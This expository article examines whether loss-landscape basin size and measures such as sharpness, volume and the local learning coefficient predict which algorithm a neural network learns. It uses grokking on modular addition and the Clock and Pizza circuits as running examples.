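# Do loss-landscape basins predict which algorithm a neural network learns?

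## Loss landscapes, basins and the algorithms inside networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, people choose an architecture (the form of the function), a set of examples with correct answers, and a training loss, which is a single number that measures how far the network's answers on those examples are from the correct ones. An optimiser then changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Nobody specifies the procedure the trained network uses to get from an input to an answer, so anyone who wants to know it has to reconstruct it from the parameters.

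The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the network's parameters. With two parameters, we can draw it as terrain, with the loss as height. A basin is a low-loss region of parameter space. It is called flat, or wide, if the loss rises slowly around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. On a common view of training, each algorithm a network could run has its own basin, and the sizes of the basins determine which one the network ends up in. If this is right, we could predict what a network will compute from the geometry of the landscape alone, without examining the network's internals. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against this view on the grounds that a network can develop two algorithms at the same time.

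### A landscape with two parameters

The simplest optimiser is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists the slope in the direction of each parameter, and it points uphill. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way and repeats:

θ ← θ − h∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters and h, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) uses a model with only two parameters, a and b, that computes f(x) = abx. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, so the loss is L = (1 − ab)²/2. If training starts at a = 2, b = 1, the model outputs 2, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). One gradient descent step with step size h = 0.1 leads to a = 1.9, b = 0.8, where the model outputs 1.52 and the loss is about 0.14. Further steps bring ab close to 1.

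The loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. Points on the curve can be compared using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in its principal directions. One eigenvalue is zero, because moving along the curve doesn't change the loss. The other, for movement across the curve, is a² + b². It equals 2 at (1, 1) and just over 16 at (4, ¼), so the valley is much narrower at the second point. Both points give exactly the same function, so in this example the difference in sharpness corresponds to no difference in behaviour.

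The quantity a² + b² is also the squared norm of the parameters (their squared distance from zero), so the flattest perfect fits are the ones with the smallest norm. Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led gradient descent to endpoints with smaller norm, in the flatter part of the valley. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) has a similar two-parameter case, in which the optimiser's step length does not depend on the steepness of the slope. The optimiser starts beside a sharp perfect fit and moves to the flattest one. So the loss alone does not determine where training stops. But we cannot tell from an endpoint near (1, 1) whether flatness or small norm accounts for it, and the same ambiguity arises in networks of realistic size.

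Most training adds weight decay, which pulls all parameters toward zero. With strength γ, the step becomes θ ← θ − h(∇L(θ) + γθ). In the example, weak decay has little effect while the loss is high. Once the parameters reach the valley floor, where the loss no longer pushes them along the curve, the decay slowly moves them toward (1, 1). Training also usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step instead of the whole training set. This takes less computation and makes the direction of each step noisy.

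### Why perfect fits form regions

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that when a network has more parameters (n) than training examples (d), the perfect fits, if any exist, typically form a smooth set of dimension n − d. Each training example imposes one equation, which removes one dimension. At a perfect fit, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues. The curve in the example above is the case with two parameters and one training example, which gives one positive eigenvalue and one zero eigenvalue. Cooper's proof assumes a loss built from the errors on single-number answers. With ℓ numbers per answer, the dimension drops to n − ℓd.

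The set of zero-loss parameters can have a large dimension and still be disconnected. The curve ab = 1 has two branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative, and any path between them crosses a point where ab = 0 and the loss is 0.5. Extra parameters can remove such a barrier. With a second pair, the model becomes f(x) = (ab + cd)x and can start from a = b = 1 and c = d = 0. First, c and d grow to 1 while a and b shrink to 0, with ab + cd held at 1. Then a and b move to −1 while c and d return to 0, again with the sum held at 1. This path connects the two branches at zero loss.

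Theorists have found the same contrast in real but small architectures. In the shallow networks studied in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020), a network with exactly the n neurons it needs has n! isolated perfect fits, one for each ordering of its neurons, while a larger network has a continuum of them. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections is a symmetry, because it changes the parameters but not the function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, including the one between a and b in the example, where one factor grows as the other shrinks. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that any network wider than the minimum has a connected set of perfect fits that includes all these reorderings.

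Experiments also suggest that the zero-loss set, meaning all parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly or nearly so, is connected. Researchers have repeatedly joined separately trained networks by curves along which training and test loss hardly change. This finding is called mode connectivity, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) sets out to explain it. But theorists have also constructed wide networks and finite datasets with isolated perfect fits, so it is safest to say only that the set looks connected. Where it is connected, a basin must be part of a larger region rather than a separate bowl, and researchers disagree about where one basin ends and the next begins.

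### The running task: addition modulo a prime

Much of the evidence comes from one small problem. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, a prime. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 50 is next to 51, or even that the symbols represent quantities.

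The standard version comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, with roughly 227,000 parameters by a count of its layer sizes. Nanda and colleagues trained it on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a weight decay of 1, and computed every step from the full training set.

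Cooper's count gives no guarantee here because there are more equations than parameters. The network returns 113 scores for every training pair, which makes about 433,000 equations. The usual classification loss also approaches zero without reaching it, so a perfect fit in this task means that the network ranks the right answer first on every training pair and has a tiny loss.

Very different procedures meet that standard. A lookup table stores the 3,830 training answers but has no entry for the other pairs, where it can do little better than guess, with a 1 in 113 chance of being right. The rule of modular addition gives the same answers on the training pairs, and so the same training loss, but is also right on every other pair. A network that acts as a lookup table is a memorising solution, and one that computes the rule is a general solution. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola,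 2026) defines general solutions as a subset of the zero-loss set, so a network could in principle move from memorising to computing the rule without its training loss rising.

### The first report of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first described networks that appear to make that transition. They trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic modulo 97 and of combined permutations, holding out part of each table. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the entries of a division table. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. They called this late rise in accuracy grokking.

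The networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. For permutations of five objects, with between 25 and 30% of the table in training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, although the networks still eventually reached 100% accuracy. On some operations, the network failed to generalise at all. On x³ + xy² + y, for example, it only memorised the training data, even with 95% of the table.

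Power and colleagues conjectured that the noise in SGD moves a network toward flatter solutions, which generalise better. As a preliminary check, they trained several networks on the permutation task from different starting points and stopped them all after the same number of steps, when about half had generalised. Sharpness and accuracy on hidden entries had a correlation of −0.80, so the flatter networks tended to be the ones that had generalised. The check leaves open whether flatness led to the general solution or came with it. Noise from small batches cannot be necessary for grokking, since the networks of Nanda and colleagues grok without it.

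*Omnigrok* (2022) also showed grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker there and needed an unusual setup. In 2026, Bertolotti and Cazzola drew on 45 studies, which offered several competing explanations and some contradictory results.

### What it means to run an algorithm

A claim that a network runs a certain algorithm is about what happens between input and output, so correct answers alone do not establish it. To test such a claim, researchers look for circuits, sets of weights that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation, and then interfere with them. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. They identified ten directions in the activity of its 512 hidden neurons that should carry the result if this is right. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, so they were sufficient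 for the task. Deleting them and keeping everything else raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than giving every answer equal odds, so they were also necessary.

A network can be correct without running that algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two procedures, depending on details of the architecture and settings. Both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds two angles, which requires multiplying quantities derived from the inputs. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two points and uses its direction from the centre to get the answer. This works badly when the points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The score a Pizza network gives to the right answer therefore depends on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this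 dependence on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none). The value was 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for their typical Clock network.

One network can also hold several algorithms. Its last layer adds up contributions from many neurons to give each candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. If some neurons belong to a lookup table and others to the rule, the score is a sum,

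s(c) = m(c) + g(c)

with m from the memorised part and g from the general part. As long as m dominates on the training pairs, the answers there follow the table, and g can change a good deal without altering one of them. Zhong and colleagues saw the effects of such a sum in a finished Pizza network. With a single circle left in place it got 32.8% of all pairs right, and with three circles 91.4%, since each copy covered gaps in the others. Nanda and colleagues pulled the table and the rule apart by deleting the rule's contribution from the scores and measuring the training loss of what remained, and by doing the reverse.

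### The question

Does some measure of basin size predict which algorithm training ends with, given the architecture, the dataset, and the optimiser and its settings? Such measures range from the curvature at a single point to the volume of a whole region. A measure counts as predictive only if we could compute it for each candidate algorithm without first checking which one the run produced. Finding afterwards that the learned algorithm lies in a flat region is weaker evidence, as in the correlation that Power and colleagues reported.

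Whether a network generalises is a separate question from which algorithm it learns. Clock and Pizza networks both generalise, so a measure could separate generalising from memorising solutions without error and still be useless for distinguishing Clock from Pizza. The two questions are easy to confuse because the competing algorithms in grokking are usually a memorised lookup table and a general rule, so knowing whether a network generalises also identifies its algorithm.

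How quickly a network generalises is also separate from which algorithm it ends with. With less data, the networks of Power and colleagues took longer to generalise but finished in the same place, and Nanda and colleagues saw a similar delay when they weakened the weight decay. Still, the algorithm a network ends with has to be defined for a stated length of training, since the division network had only memorised its training data at 50,000 steps but had learned a general solution by a million.

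Whether basins predict the algorithm a network learns depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza networks as two versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Zhong and colleagues treat them as different algorithms. A measure of basin size that doesn't predict which of the two a network learns would fail by their standard, but it could still pass by the coarser one, which leaves no difference between the two to predict.

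## The case that training finds the widest basin

The claim that basin size decides what a network learns has two parts: networks in wide basins generalise better than those in narrow ones, and training is more likely to end in a wide basin. Either part could be true without the other, and researchers arrived at them about twenty years apart.

### Flat minima and large batches

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error is small and every setting gives almost the same function. They argued that such regions should generalise because networks in them can be described in few bits. At a sharp minimum, each parameter has to be given to many digits because a small rounding error spoils the fit, while at a flat minimum a few digits are enough. If a parameter can move by Δ in either direction with little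 effect on the output, each halving of Δ adds one bit to its description. The total number of bits is therefore a constant minus the logarithm of the product of the Δs, and that product is proportional to the volume of a box inside the flat region. According to the minimum description length principle, the shortest description of the data is the most likely to hold for new data, so the network with the bigger box should generalise better.

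They built an optimiser that searches for large boxes and tried it on a noisy classification task with 200 training examples, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%. Ten networks with ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the flat search ended at most 0.25 points above it. The flat search had switched off all but one hidden neuron in each network, and the remaining one had an input weight of 30 or −30. Flatness and small norm coincide in the model f(x) = abx, but here the flat solution had a very large weight. The experiment supports the idea that flat regions generalise, but not that ordinary training finds them, since it missed them in all ten runs.

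Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) strengthened support for that second idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on images and speech, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Large batches lowered test accuracy for all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, although training accuracy was similar. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around each endpoint. The loss rose 9 to 220 times as much around the large-batch endpoints as around the small-batch ones.

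The difference in sharpness does not reliably predict the loss in accuracy, however. On handwritten digits, the large-batch endpoint was about 170 times as sharp but lost only 0.2 points. A shallow network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, became only 9 times as sharp but lost 3.1 points. The comparison is rough because the networks and data differ. The cause of the accuracy gap is also uncertain. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments in which the gap came from the smaller number of updates that large batches allow, and disappeared when the researchers adjusted that number.

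### How small differences in width compound

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the current form of this view, the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Under this hypothesis, solutions that generalise fill far more of the low-loss region than solutions that don't, so almost any method of reaching low loss will find one that does. As evidence, they reported that optimisers that don't use gradients, including random guessing, matched the test accuracy of SGD on small training sets.

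The hypothesis is plausible because of how volume behaves in many dimensions. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. If xᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th principal direction and κᵢ is the Hessian eigenvalue for that direction, the loss rises by

½(κ₁x₁² + κ₂x₂² + … + κₙxₙ²).

The points where it rises by at most ε form an ellipsoid, whose radius in direction i is rᵢ = √(2ε/κᵢ). The volume of an ellipsoid is the product of its radii times a constant Cₙ that depends only on the number of dimensions, so

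V = Cₙ r₁r₂…rₙ = Cₙ (2ε)^(n/2) / √(det H),

where det H, the determinant of the Hessian, is the product of its eigenvalues. For two basins A and B of the same network, the constants cancel and V_A/V_B = √(det H_B / det H_A).

By this formula for the radius, the valley ab = 1 is 2.8 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (4, ¼). That is a modest difference for a single direction, but if basin A is just 1% wider than basin B in each of 10,000 directions, its volume is 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43, times as large. With the 227,000 parameters of the modular addition network, the same 1% gives a factor of about 10^981. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that a basin twice as wide in each of n directions has 2ⁿ times the volume. With ratios this large, a method that picked low-loss points at random would practically never land in the narrower basin.

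Volumes in real networks do have exponents of this size. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated that a random draw from its initialisation distribution has a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model.

The formula gives an infinite volume when an eigenvalue is zero, because the determinant is then zero. Cooper's count of dimensions implies that large networks have many zero eigenvalues. Suppose we cut off each flat direction at a distance 100 times the typical radius of a curved one. Each additional flat direction then multiplies the volume by 100, so 22 of them outweigh the 1% advantage in 10,000 directions. The number of flat directions can therefore matter more than the curvature of the rest, an idea that the local learning coefficient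 makes precise.

A large total volume also doesn't require a wide basin, because a million narrow basins that contain the same kind of solution can together fill more space than one wide basin. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines the hypothesis by the total volume of well-generalising solutions among all perfect fits, and notes that Scherlis and Belrose, as well as Fan and colleagues, look at the volume of basins with low training loss. The total is the relevant quantity for predicting an algorithm, because it doesn't matter which copy of the algorithm training finds.

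Even the total volume need not favour generalisation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep enough compared with its width. When the network is wide enough compared with its depth, the hypothesis fails and gradient descent is necessary for good generalisation.

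### Why simple functions should fill more volume

The usual explanation for why solutions that generalise should occupy the larger volume is that simple functions have more parameter settings. Suppose a network has N parameters that are each either on or off. If a function requires particular values for k of them and the rest can take any value, 2^(N−k) settings produce it. A function that requires particular values for ten more parameters has about a thousandth as many settings. The number of settings thus falls exponentially with the amount of information needed to specify the function.

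Pakman and colleagues describe evidence that real architectures behave similarly. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that the probability of getting a given function from random parameters varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in random networks. When they moved the networks toward a "chaotic" regime, the preference for simple functions weakened and generalisation got worse.

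For modular addition, suppose that every network that hasn't learned the rule answers the 3,830 training pairs at random. Only 1 in 113^3,830 of these networks, or about 1 in 10^7,863, would be a lookup table that gets every pair right by luck. A network that computes the rule gets them all right however many there are. So the rule fills most of the zero-loss set if more than about 1 in 10^7,863 of all parameter settings compute it. This number is only an illustration, because networks with random parameters don't answer at random. But the calculation suggests why the size of the training set matters. Each additional pair divides the share of parameter settings that are lookup tables by 113 and leaves the share that compute the rule unchanged. With too little data, lookup tables fill more of the zero-loss set, and sampling by volume would favour memorisation.

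*Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a forum post, proposes a mechanism linking simplicity to flat directions. If an early layer discards the information that distinguishes two inputs, later layers treat them identically, and the two examples impose overlapping constraints on the later parameters. The set of perfect fits can then have more dimensions than Cooper's count gives. However, in the post's experiments on tiny networks, with about 20 parameters and 4 training examples, neither the dimension of the set nor the complexity of the circuit predicted much about which solution training found.

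Pakman and colleagues think simplicity should replace volume as the explanation for generalisation. They consider it either circular or ill-defined to say that generalising solutions have large volume, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set. An architecture's preference for simple functions, by contrast, exists before anyone chooses a task. Simplicity could help predict whether a network learns a lookup table or a rule, since these differ greatly in complexity, but it may not help predict which of two general algorithms the network learns for the same task, since those may be similarly complex.

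### Training as sampling

Volume only matters if training is sensitive to it. One reason to think so is that SGD might behave like a method of drawing random samples from the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the distribution

p(θ) ∝ ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the prior, the distribution of parameters before seeing any data, and L is the loss, scaled so that it measures how improbable the data are given the parameters. At equal loss, the chance of landing in a region is then just its volume under the prior. Mingard and colleagues (2021) gave evidence that SGD samples functions in approximately this way. But Pakman and colleagues note that the argument depends on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

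Scherlis and Belrose, who favour the volume hypothesis, think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. Adding equal noise in every direction would produce such samples in theory, but only after an unrealistically long time. The noise in SGD is also stronger in steep directions, which distorts the distribution inside each basin. Scherlis and Belrose instead defend the weaker claim that the probability of ending in a basin is proportional to the surrounding region's volume under the prior, however the weights are distributed within the basin. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* reaches a similar compromise by modelling SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In the long run, if SGD settles locally, its distribution is effectively a tempered posterior (one that weights the loss more or less strongly), adjusted for how accessible each region is. SGD could therefore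 be more likely to end in one region than in another of equal volume.

The choice of optimiser may matter too. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the Adam family of optimisers, which most grokking experiments use, partly undoes the advantage of simple functions. Its adaptive step sizes bring training closer to moving through the space of functions, where simple functions no longer take up more of the space. They offer this as a possible reason why Adam often generalises worse than SGD.

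### Escape from narrow basins

Keskar and colleagues proposed a more mechanical explanation, that noise from small batches knocks a network out of narrow basins but is too weak to knock it out of wide ones. To test this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved a copy after each pass, and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few passes still ended at sharp minima and generalised poorly, as expected if large-batch training settles into the nearest basin. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) reports that small-batch training ended farther from its starting point, which also fits the explanation.

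Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, puts the argument in a form borrowed from chemistry, where Eyring's formula gives the rate at which molecules cross an energy barrier. If entropy is the logarithm of volume, the formula for leaving a basin becomes

rate ∝ (V_pass / V_basin) e^(−ΔL/T),

where ΔL is the height of the lowest pass out of the basin, V_pass is the volume around that pass and T is the strength of the noise. If two basins have equal barriers, a network leaves the one with twice the volume half as often. Given how width compounds, a slightly wider basin could hold a network for an astronomically longer time.

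The formula applies only when noise has to push the network over a barrier. If the zero-loss set is connected, as experiments suggest, a network could move from a memorising solution to a general one without crossing any barrier, and the formula would not describe the move. Kozyrev also assumes that the noise is uniform, which it is not in SGD.

### Grokking as a random walk

Beren Millidge's blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022) applies the sampling picture to a connected zero-loss set, in an account Millidge describes as speculative. In a network with few spare parameters, the perfect fits form separate islands. SGD reaches the nearest one, which is almost certainly a poor one, and stays there. As the number of parameters grows, the islands merge into a continuous surface. Training first brings the network to a mostly random point on this surface, where it memorises the data. Noise alone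 then moves the network along the surface until it happens to reach a region that generalises.

On this account, weight decay shortens the search. It acts like a prior that concentrates probability near zero, so if general solutions lie there, there is a smaller region to search. But the original post doesn't explain why a network stays at a general solution once it reaches one. Millidge's follow-up, *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), suggests two reasons. Where the loss surface is steep, a random step raises the loss a lot, and the correction that follows leaves the network farther from where it started. Where the surface is flat, the network returns to nearly the same place. It therefore drifts toward flat regions and slows down there. Flat regions also have more volume, so even an unbiased random walk would spend most of its time in them.

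If the account is right, a network should wander for a long time without getting steadily closer to the general solution, and that solution should lie in a flatter and larger region than the memorising one. The long delay before the network generalises would be the time it takes to explore the loss surface. Kozyrev estimates this time as roughly the square of the time needed to memorise. That fits the division network of Power and colleagues, which took 1,000 steps to memorise and nearly a million to generalise. But squaring the time gives a different answer if we count passes through the data instead of steps, so one match is weak evidence.

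A larger problem is that the noise can be tiny or absent. With squared error, a network that fits every example exactly has a zero gradient on each of them, so every batch gradient is zero too and the noise disappears. With the usual classification loss, the gradients become tiny but don't reach zero. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked without any batch noise, so a random walk driven by batches can't be the general explanation of grokking, though it may contribute in other experiments.

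### Rescaling a network changes its sharpness

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a basin's width is informative about the solution inside it. Dinh and colleagues (2017), whose objection Fan and colleagues discuss, showed that the usual measures of sharpness can change while the function the network computes stays the same. Their argument uses a property of the ReLU, a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α.

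Take a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = v·ReLU(ux). If we replace u with αu and v with v/α, the two changes cancel:

(v/α)·ReLU(αux) = v·ReLU(ux).

For positive weights and inputs, this is the model f(x) = abx again, and rescaling moves the network along the valley of perfect fits. If we start from u = v = 1, the curvature across the valley becomes α² + 1/α², which is about 100 for α = 10 and about 10,000 for α = 100. We can therefore take a network that generalises well and make it as sharp as we like without changing any of its outputs.

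Volume has the same weakness. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second has n₂, rescaling stretches every region by α in n₁ directions and shrinks it by α in n₂ directions, which multiplies its volume by α^(n₁−n₂). In a network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, n₁ is 50,176 and n₂ is 640, so α = 2 multiplies the volume by about 10^14,912. With one weight in each layer, the factor is 1, and Fan and colleagues show an example in which the volume stays the same.

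Defenders of flatness can reasonably reply that training may never reach these sharp copies, but this makes the explanation depend on the optimiser again. Researchers have therefore also looked for better measures of flatness. Fan and colleagues scale each random perturbation to the size of the weights it changes. In the example, changing u and v by fixed percentages has the same effect on the loss for every α, so a measure based on percentages doesn't depend on the rescaling.

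Scherlis and Belrose instead measure a region's volume by the probability that the initialisation distribution assigns to it. This keeps every volume finite, even when the loss stays flat forever in some direction. It also gives extreme copies very little probability. If each weight is initialised with a standard deviation of 1, the probability density at (100, 0.01) is about e^5,000 times lower than at (1, 1). Adding up the probability along the whole valley gives one number for the function, whichever copy we start from. But this volume depends on parameter norm as well as width, because a Gaussian initialisation has higher density near zero. If the volume predicts what training finds, the reason could be the norm rather than the width.

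### Do flatter networks generalise better?

The evidence depends on what researchers vary. When the training data stay fixed and only the training method changes, flatter networks usually do better. Fan and colleagues found that small batches and sharpness-aware minimisation both led to larger basins and better test accuracy, though the improvement from sharpness-aware minimisation was modest. This optimiser reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood instead of the loss at a single point. They also trained networks on extra examples with wrong labels. These "poisoned" networks still fitted the original data but generalised badly, and they nearly always had smaller basins. Scherlis and Belrose found the same for a poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million parameters.

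However, according to Fan and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) reported experiments in which flatness appeared to correlate with worse generalisation. Pakman and colleagues cite the same work to support their view that flatness often correlates with better generalisation but may not cause it.

In Fan and colleagues' own main experiment, varying the amount of data reversed the correlation. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and then measured each network's basin in the loss landscape of one small fraction. A network trained on 60 digits reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 digits, but the network trained on all 60,000 had the smaller basin in the landscape of those 60. The same happened with photographs.

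Training on 60 digits finds the larger basin, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but that basin contains the worse solution. More data helps because it shrinks the basins of poor solutions faster than those of good ones, until the good solutions have the largest basins. The preference for large basins was less clear in modular arithmetic. With enough data, training sometimes ended in a smaller basin than networks trained on larger datasets did, though the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

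They also measured basin volume during grokking, in a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 97 from about a third of the pairs. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss hardly changed while test accuracy rose sharply. The volume fell steadily throughout, including while test accuracy was still flat. The random-walk account predicts the opposite, that a long search ends in a larger region.

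The measurement covers only the part of a basin that straight lines from the trained network can reach, and the largest radius among 500 random directions dominates the estimate. General solutions could also be so numerous that their small basins add up to a large total volume, which is how Fan and colleagues defend the volume hypothesis in similar cases. But a network that drifts toward wide regions and stays in them would not move steadily into a narrower one. Something else must have pushed it there, perhaps weight decay, which their optimiser, AdamW, applies at every step.

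## The case for the learning coefficient as the right measure of a basin

Flat directions and rescaling both make curvature an unreliable measure of a basin's width. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models where many parameter settings give the same function. The theory avoids both problems by measuring how fast a basin shrinks as the loss tolerance gets stricter. Watanabe's measure, the learning coefficient, covers the whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum so that researchers could apply it to trained networks.

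### How fast a basin shrinks

Take a minimum of the loss, draw a ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The constant c depends on the basin's curvature, and the multiplicity m is a whole number. If m = 1, the logarithm drops out and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying a point in the region then takes λ more bits, so the LLC extends Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument about description length. A basin with a smaller λ keeps more of its volume as ε shrinks.

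For the round bowl L = x² + y², the points with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. In general, a basin that curves upward in all N directions has λ = N/2, whether it is wide or narrow.

The loss L = x²y² is zero wherever x or y is zero, so its minima form a cross. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area with loss at most ε is 4√ε(1 − ½ log ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Each arm alone would also have λ = 1/2, because the loss rises in only one direction away from it. The crossing of the arms adds the logarithm. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the disc 100 times smaller but the low-loss area around the cross only about 6 times smaller. At the centre of the cross the Hessian is zero, as it would be if the loss were constant.

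In the valley ab = 1, one direction is curved and one is flat, so λ = 1/2 at every point. The sharp fit at (4, ¼) and the flat one at (1, 1) differ only in c. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, invertible change of parameters alters λ, which answers the objection about rescaling. But this means λ leaves out much of what people usually mean by width. For example, making a basin 1% wider in each of 10,000 curved directions multiplies its volume by about 10^43 without changing λ.

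A third loss that Lau and colleagues use, x²y⁴, has minima that form the same cross. The loss rises as x² away from the arm x = 0, which gives λ = 1/2 there, and as y⁴ away from the arm y = 0, which gives λ = 1/4. At the centre, where the arms meet, λ is also 1/4. A connected zero-loss set can therefore contain regions with different LLCs.

In such a case, λ depends on the size of the ball. Hennick and De Baerdemacker point out that enlarging the ball can never increase λ, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest coefficient at any point inside it. A small ball around a point on the first arm has λ = 1/2, but a ball large enough to reach the centre has λ = 1/4. So if a lookup table and a rule belong to one connected set, the LLC of the lookup table depends on where we decide its basin ends.

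### The free-energy rule

From here on, n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. A Bayesian learner gives each region a probability proportional to the integral of e^(−nL) over the region, weighted by the prior. Points whose loss is much more than 1/n above the region's minimum L* contribute little to this integral. The others fill a volume of roughly V(1/n) and contribute about e^(−nL*) each. With m = 1, the integral is therefore about c e^(−nL*) n^(−λ), up to a constant factor. Its negative logarithm is called the free energy:

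F ≈ nL* + λ log n + constant.

The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Free energy has one term that penalises poor fit and grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples, and another that penalises complexity and grows in proportion to log n. Because n grows faster than log n, a complex solution that fits better can become more probable than a simple one as the data increase.

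Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, while solution B has no excess loss and λ = 20. With n training examples, their free energies are 0.01n + 5 log n and 20 log n, which are equal at about n = 14,400. With 1,000 examples, the free energies are 44.5 for A and 138.2 for B, so A's posterior probability is more than 10^40 times B's. With 100,000 examples, they are about 1,058 and 230, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours B, even though neither solution has changed.

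The formula predicts no such switch in grokking, where both solutions fit the training data. The loss terms then cancel, and the solution with the smaller λ is favored by a margin that grows with log n. If that is the general solution, a Bayesian learner should prefer it from the start, as long as n is large enough for the formula to apply.

The neglected constant can also matter. Width alone gives the basin with 10^43 times the volume a free energy about 99 lower. With 3,830 training examples, log n is about 8.25, so a difference of 12 in λ would cancel this advantage. Leaving width out of the rule is therefore safe only when the difference in λ is large.

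### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues start from the trained parameters and take many small, noisy gradient steps, with a pull back toward the starting point that keeps the walk local. They estimate λ as

(n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start).

The estimate of the learning coefficient is small if random movements of the weights barely raise the loss. In a quadratic basin, each curved direction adds about ½ to the estimate and each flat direction adds nothing, which matches the coefficient's true value.

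They tested the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations, because a formula published by Aoyagi in 2024 gives the true LLC for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) each gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached zero training loss. Since the true LLC of ResNet18 is unknown, only the differences between runs are informative.

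The estimate can go wrong in several ways. If the steps are too small or too few, the walk doesn't spread out and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors push it up. If the network isn't quite at a minimum, the walk can reach a lower loss than it started with, and the estimate comes out negative, which is impossible for the true λ. A strong pull toward its starting point can also keep the walk from revealing the shape of the landscape.

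In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained network with different step sizes and pulls, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that researchers should compare estimates only when the settings are identical, and that any estimate is difficult to compare with a theoretical value.

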